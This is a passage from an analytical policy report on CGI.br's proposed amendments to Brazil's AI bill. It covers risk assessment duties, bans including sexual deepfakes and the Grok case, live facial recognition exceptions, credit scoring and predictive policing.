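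CGI.br's own reasoning about another bill weakens this argument. In its *Nota pública sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 4.557/2024* (2025), CGI.br opposed supervision by Anatel partly because it thought one body should not regulate both telecommunications infrastructure and internet protocols. By the same logic, managing domain names and addresses gives a body no special authority over the AI applications that run on top of them. CGI.br could fairly reply that it is asking to advise, whereas Anatel would supervise. But then its claim has to rest on the quality of its advice rather than its control of the .br registry.

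#### One seat or several voices?

The government's bill describes CRIA as a committee of civil society and business, especially companies that adopt AI and people affected by it. CGI.br already includes both groups, along with scientists and a large government bloc. If CGI.br had a seat on CRIA alongside business associations and civil society organisations, some of them could be represented both directly and through CGI.br. Ministries and Anatel would also gain an indirect voice on CRIA, although the bill's description of the committee does not mention government.

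A CGI.br seat could still be useful because, under the consensus rule, any position CGI.br brought to CRIA would already include compromises between its sectors, whereas an ordinary member speaks for only one side. But CGI.br agrees slowly and often in general terms, as it did on this bill, so its representative might have nothing to say on the questions that divide business from civil society. CGI.br did not say how many seats it wanted, who would fill them or how the plenary would instruct its representatives.

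### Two different bodies called CRIA

CGI.br treated the CRIA of each bill as essentially the same body, but the texts do not support this. Article 53 of the Senate bill, which Palma quotes, creates a council that produces guidelines and provides a permanent forum for collaboration with sectoral authorities and civil society. The council is meant to make the ANPD's work easier, and its three listed functions are suggesting actions, producing studies and public debates, and spreading knowledge. The list does not include technical and scientific advice, where CGI.br's case is weakest.

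Under Article 19, as quoted in a document from the Câmara dos Deputados, the Senate's CRIA would also work with the ANPD to provide a software library related to labelling AI-generated content. This practical task would suit NIC.br, which already runs technical services used across the country, better than most of the advisory functions. CGI.br overlooked it because it took its list of functions from the other bill.

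A more serious obstacle is that Gomes rejected a senator's amendment to add three representatives of business confederations to the SIA. He explained that the system was meant to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors of society. CGI.br could answer that the bill names civil society as a partner in CRIA and that Article 68 directs governments to develop AI through multistakeholder governance. But CGI.br's request fits the government's version much better, because that version expressly gives civil society and business a place on the committee.

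Data Privacy Brasil also wants seats for several sectors, but on CECIA, the committee of specialists. It proposes balancing the membership among government, scientists, business and civil society, with attention to regional, gender and racial diversity, and having the ANPD pay for a permanent secretariat. That mix of sectors would resemble CGI.br's own composition but fit poorly with the government's bill, which requires CECIA's specialists to be independent of the industries that the system regulates.

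Under either bill, the executive would decide which bodies join CRIA. Passing the law would therefore not give CGI.br a seat unless deputies named it in the text, and CGI.br proposed no such wording in January. Without it, a seat would depend on the government, whose council of ministers CGI.br declined to criticise.

### The bill to put CGI.br under Anatel

CGI.br has also had to defend its existing role. *PL 4557/2024* (2024) would amend the telecommunications law so that the federal government, acting through the telecommunications regulator Anatel, would set Brazil's internet governance model and supervise CGI.br's activities. Anatel would also oversee NIC.br's operations.

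In April 2025, CGI.br objected that nobody had consulted it and that the problems cited to justify the bill did not exist. It pointed out that government, including Anatel, already takes part in its decisions, and that government representatives must hold three of the seven seats on NIC.br's board. It defended its record of publishing minutes and accounts, and offered to discuss improvements to the model.

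This dispute may help explain why CGI.br wants a recognised place in AI oversight. Its present structure comes from a decree, which a president can change, and a role in a new national system would make it harder to treat the committee as part of telecommunications policy. This is an inference, since CGI.br did not mention PL 4557/2024 in its November or January note on AI. An advisory seat would offer little protection, because the executive could presumably take it away and Anatel could still be put in charge of supervising CGI.br. Even a mention in statute offers limited protection. The Marco Civil already provides for consulting the committee, and a deputy still proposed putting it under Anatel.

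## Which powers and duties would CGI.br rewrite?

In its technical note of March 2026, CGI.br asks the Chamber to change how the bill sorts AI systems by risk. It proposes rewording Articles 12, 13 and 14 and deleting Article 77. It proposes no changes to the chapter on the SIA, but some of its other changes would give new powers to the sectoral authorities, or to the residual regulator where no sectoral authority exists. These bodies could ban a system whose developer keeps failing to prevent misuse, create exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, and decide whether content moderation is high risk.

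| Provision | Senate text | CGI.br's version |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | A company may assess its system's risk category before release or use | It must do so |
| Article 13, item I | Bans systems meant for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material | Adds sexual images of people who have not consented |
| Article 13, § 1 | Developers must take measures against those uses | Repeated failure, proven in proceedings, can lead to a ban on the system |
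| Article 13, item II | Bans universal social scoring by government if it is illegitimate or disproportionate | Bans it without that condition |
| Article 13, item IV | Bans live biometric identification in public, with four exceptions | Deletes the exceptions but lets regulators create others |
| Article 14, item X | Includes predicting crimes from personal profiles in the high-risk list | Deletes the prediction clause |
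| Article 14, new item XIII | No entry for credit scoring | Makes credit scoring high risk |
| Article 77 | Leaves AI for content moderation to a separate law | Deletes the article |

The note is much more specific than the one CGI.br issued in November 2025. CGI.br now wants to keep the bill's copyright section as a basic set of rights and duties that later rules can fill in. It still does not discuss workers' rights or how developers and users should share liability.

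### Article 12: a compulsory risk assessment

In a preliminary assessment, a company compares its system with the bill's lists of banned and high-risk uses. CGI.br would require this assessment by changing "poderá" (may) in the Senate text to "deverá" (must).

CGI.br finds it contradictory that the bill makes companies responsible for identifying and managing their own risks but lets them skip the first step, the assessment, which shows whether a system is legal at all and which duties apply to it. Under an older, more prescriptive model of regulation, the state worked out the risks of an activity and told companies what to do. In the 1980s and 1990s, critics came to see that model as costly and inefficient, and regulators shifted part of the work to companies. The bill adopts this newer approach.

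The contradiction is only partial, because a high-risk system carries the same duties whether or not its developer has assessed it, and Article 12 already lets a sectoral authority demand an assessment. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the bill from the industry federation of Minas Gerais, even describes the assessment as compulsory for high-risk, generative and general-purpose AI. But a company normally learns that its system is high risk by assessing it. A small firm might sell software that ranks job applicants and think of it as an office tool. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the firm must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and the applicants have a right to human review. Under the Senate text, the firm might learn this only when a rejected applicant complains.

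The assessment was compulsory in an earlier draft. Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, said he had made it a good practice out of respect for economic freedom. *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have added the word "voluntary" to the article, but the Senate text does not contain it. As an incentive, the text says a company that carries out the assessment may get credit for it if it later faces a penalty. CGI.br would delete the paragraph offering this credit, which makes little sense once the assessment is a duty.

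An obvious objection is the amount of work, since every company would have to check every system, including spam filters and other tools that are plainly neither banned nor high risk. CGI.br replies that the check can be a simple stage of development, possibly using a regulator's template, and that regulators should allow a simplified version for small and medium-sized firms and for systems with little effect on fundamental rights. It cites the EU's AI Act. Under that law, a provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk category must document its reasons and register the system, but does not have to follow set technical steps. The EU example supports keeping the assessment short more than it supports requiring one for every system, because the EU rule covers only systems in areas the Act already lists.

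CGI.br's proposed article lets regulators decide when companies may use a simplified assessment, but does not mention small firms or low-impact systems. If the law took effect before regulators had decided, a bakery with a chatbot would have the same duty as a bank. The Ministry of Management proposed a solution in a September 2025 presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados. The assessment would still be compulsory, but the authority would have to publish an official simplified method within two years and before the law took effect.

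Civil society groups also want the assessment to be compulsory. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, points out that the duty would not burden experiments because Article 1 exempts research and testing before release. The coalition would let sectoral authorities waive the assessment for small companies and start-ups, while CGI.br's stricter version would let them only simplify it.

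#### Small firms and research bodies

In November, CGI.br requested lighter duties for small firms and research institutions, and in March it argued that the Senate text already largely provides them. Article 7 provides for simpler procedures and special deadlines when small firms have to explain a system's decisions. Article 67 calls for different criteria for small companies and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry, and Article 73 calls for simplified rules for some research and public-interest projects. For systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose, the bill adds little to providers' existing legal duties beyond requiring them to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

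CGI.br supports lighter duties for small firms even when their systems are high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede does not, because it fears that large groups would avoid the full duties by buying small firms that had already developed risky systems. The coalition has a point, because a biased hiring model harms the applicants it rejects whatever the size of its vendor. Simpler forms and longer deadlines would help small firms without much danger to anyone else, but exemptions from testing or human review would be harder to justify.

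### Articles 15, 16 and 77: adding to the high-risk list

CGI.br wants to keep the bill's list of high-risk uses open so that the law can cover technologies that do not yet exist. Articles 15 and 16 let regulators add uses to the list after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. A new use must meet at least one criterion in the bill, such as significant effects on a vulnerable group. Regulators must also give companies a transition period. A company that thinks its system is not high risk can petition the sectoral authority, attaching its preliminary assessment.

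Gomes also defended the open list on grounds of fair competition. With a closed list, a company whose risky product was left off would have an advantage over competitors whose similar products were on it. With an open list, however, a company might invest in a lightly regulated product that is later classified as high risk. This worry extends beyond business. Data Privacy Brasil asks in its *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) how to limit regulators' discretion for the sake of legal certainty.

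CGI.br would forbid automatic or open-ended additions to the list, require explicit technical reasons and give companies reasonable time to adapt. Article 16 already contains some of these safeguards, but CGI.br describes the others only in its commentary, so deputies would have to draft the wording. Even without those, the open list seems the better choice. Companies would have a consultation and a transition period to prepare, while a closed list would leave people harmed by an unlisted system waiting for Congress to amend the law.

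Article 77 excludes AI used to moderate online content from this process. CGI.br wants to delete the whole article, arguing that such systems can violate freedom of expression and that it makes no sense to stop regulators from acting when they do. The article resembles an amendment from Senator Marcos Rogério (2024), who wanted AI for content moderation and recommendation to be regulated only by a specific law. Gomes recorded that amendment as rejected in his committee report. He defended taking internet applications off the high-risk list by saying that the entry was too generic and that the law should never be used to restrict free expression. Both sides appeal to freedom of expression, but the senators feared that a regulator might restrict it, while CGI.br is worried about restrictions by the platforms' own systems.

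If the article were deleted, regulators would still have to follow the procedure in Article 16 to classify content moderation as high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would go further and add large-scale recommendation systems directly to the high-risk list if they are designed to maximise engagement and threaten fundamental rights.

CGI.br's proposal leaves a gap because it does not ask to restore danger to information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process as a criterion for classifying systems as high risk. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed this criterion in a deal to get the bill through the Senate. Without it, a regulator could still classify a moderation system as high risk because of harm to children, for example, but could not rely directly on the danger to expression that CGI.br emphasises.

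CGI.br accepts that regulators would need to coordinate their rules with the Marco Civil and any future platform law, but doesn't suggest how. The ANPD would probably decide whether moderation is high risk, because social media platforms have no obvious sectoral authority. Under the government's companion bill, the council of ministers could require the ANPD to review that question, which would be unlikely to reassure people who already fear political control of speech.

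### Article 13: the Grok example

Item I of Article 13 bans systems "com o propósito de" (with the purpose of) causing certain harms. CGI.br uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to show the limits of this wording. In January 2026, the consumer institute Idec asked the Brazilian government to suspend Grok over violations of the rights of women, children and teenagers. Grok was accused of generating abusive images on a large scale without the consent of the people in them.

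Under the Senate text, the ban would not apply, because xAI presents Grok as a general assistant and did not design it to make such images. Paragraph 1 would still require xAI to take measures against the creation of child abuse material, and a regulator could penalise it for failing to. But no item on the list deals with sexual images of adults.

Under CGI.br's version, Grok would also be legal at first. The ANPD, probably acting as residual regulator, would open proceedings against xAI. If it proved that the company had repeatedly failed to take measures, it could classify Grok as an excessive risk and ban it. A separate new item would extend the list to nudity and sexual content made without the express consent of the people shown, more than 90% of whom are women, according to a study CGI.br cites. Both changes are needed to cover the whole case.

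Coalizão Direitos na Rede prefers to delete the words about purpose, so that the ban would cover any system that makes child abuse material possible. This would work faster against Grok, but if read literally it could ban almost any image generator, because determined users often get around safeguards. CGI.br's version first gives developers a chance to fix the problem, which is fairer to companies that make a real effort.

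However, CGI.br's new paragraph does not define "repeated", so a single failure that produced thousands of images in a week might not be enough for a ban. It also refers to banning the system, although disabling Grok's image function might solve the problem without affecting its other uses. Article 12 gives the ANPD the power to reclassify systems in collaboration with sectoral authorities, but the new paragraph would let each sectoral authority ban a system in its own proceedings. A developer that sells to several industries could therefore face conflicting decisions.

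Industry objects to the risk categories themselves. In FIEMG's guide, one contributor complains that "high risk" and "excessive risk" come from foreign models, especially European regulation, and do not fit Brazilian liability law. He notes that the Civil Code already makes people liable without fault for certain dangerous activities. That liability may be enough to compensate a victim, but it would not take the AI system off the market.

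CGI.br also wants the ban on social scoring to apply without any test of legitimacy or proportionality, because the committee considers it inherently illegitimate for government to make access to services depend on a universal score.

### Live facial recognition

The Senate text bans live biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for:

- criminal investigations, with a court order and when no other means of proof is available;
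- searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or safety;
- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison;
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and restrictive measures.

CGI.br argues that these exceptions defeat the ban because the technology has to scan everyone to find one person. The argument is strongest for the exception for catching someone in the act, because a camera can do that only if it is already running. Police looking for a known fugitive could switch a system on after getting a court order, although it would still scan every passer-by while it ran.

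Facial recognition is already widespread in Brazil. CGI.br cites December 2025 figures from O Panóptico, a monitoring project run by the research centre CESeC, which counted 495 active facial recognition projects in public security and 87,154,023 people potentially under surveillance, or about two in five Brazilians. The second figure is the number of people the projects could reach, not the number they have scanned, and some of the projects may not identify people live. CGI.br also cites Buenos Aires as an example of a system used beyond its original purpose. The city introduced facial recognition to find about 40,000 fugitives, but the authorities used it to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

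CGI.br adds that the bill does not expressly classify the excepted uses as high risk, so the main duties might not apply to them. Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls this a "normative limbo". Article 23 closes part of the gap by requiring an algorithmic impact assessment before biometric identification. It also requires public bodies to stop using a system if they cannot substantially reduce the risks.

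CGI.br deletes all four exceptions but adds two paragraphs that could restore some of them. The first lets the sectoral authority or residual regulator create exceptions for public security, criminal prosecution and missing people, after a public consultation and a risk assessment. The second requires a specific law to govern any such exceptions, with court supervision and human review.

These paragraphs are consistent if Congress has to pass the specific law first and regulators then work within it. Until Congress passed that law, the ban would have no exceptions. This reading also matches CGI.br's complaint that Brazil still lacks the law on data in policing that its general data protection law calls for. But CGI.br does not say that the law must come first. A regulator could claim that it may create exceptions before the law is passed, and police might then keep most of their present uses.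 Adding a sentence that makes the exceptions depend on the law already being in force would settle this.

It is also unclear who would decide on exceptions. Sectoral authorities can regulate government activity as well as industries. The Ministry of Justice might therefore claim that role for policing, although it runs Córtex, a surveillance programme that CGI.br cites as an example of abuse. If constant scanning makes the Senate's exceptions unacceptable, it would make a regulator's exceptions unacceptable too. The two paragraphs look like a compromise between members who wanted a complete ban and members who did not, though CGI.br does not say so.

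Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to ban police use of live identification, with no exceptions. But its draft bans live identification only "for public security purposes", whereas the Senate's ban has no such limit. A shopping centre that scanned its customers for marketing would fall under the Senate's ban and CGI.br's, but apparently not the coalition's.

### Article 14: credit scoring and crime prediction

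Credit bureaus such as Serasa and SPC Brasil use machine learning to score how likely each person in the population is to pay their debts. CGI.br wants to classify these scores as high risk because they can affect loans, insurance and job applications, and can discriminate against people through data such as their postcode. It cites Serasa's Mosaic model, which sorted people into groups such as "ageing in the periphery" and "undisciplined consumers".

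High-risk status would give people the right to receive an explanation, challenge a score and have a human review it. CGI.br overstates the current gap when it describes people as otherwise unable to ask for explanations. The data protection law already lets people request a review of solely automated decisions, as FIEMG points out. The change would matter most when a bank employee makes the final decision relying on an AI-generated score, because that decision is not solely automated.

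Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wants credit scoring on the list. FIEMG takes no position on credit scoring, but warns that human review of every automated decision would be expensive and considers this a reason to reserve the right to review for systems with greater impact. Credit bureaus could likewise object that they produce too many scores to review affordably. But a refused mortgage is a serious consequence, and only people who challenged their scores would need a review.

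Even with the new item, the Central Bank could still exempt some lending models under Article 16. The item might not cover tenant screening, because predicting whether someone will pay the rent is not clearly a credit assessment.

CGI.br would also correct a contradiction about crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems meant to use people's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of committing crimes, but Article 14 treats predicting offences from personal profiles as high risk, and therefore legal. CGI.br would delete the Article 14 provision. It argues that such prediction violates the presumption of innocence and directs police towards groups they already watch closely, and that better technology cannot fix either problem. AI for judging the credibility of evidence would remain high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede agrees that crime prediction by profiling should be banned.

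Two related uses would remain legal. The ban covers only assessments of people and groups, so police could still use a system that ranks streets by expected burglaries, even though CGI.br describes predictive policing as forecasting where and when crimes will happen. CGI.br also leaves unchanged an item on the bill's high-risk list that allows police to search large datasets for behavioural patterns and profiles. Without a clearer boundary, a police force could describe a banned prediction tool as a legal search for patterns. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would at least require police to anonymise the data first where possible.
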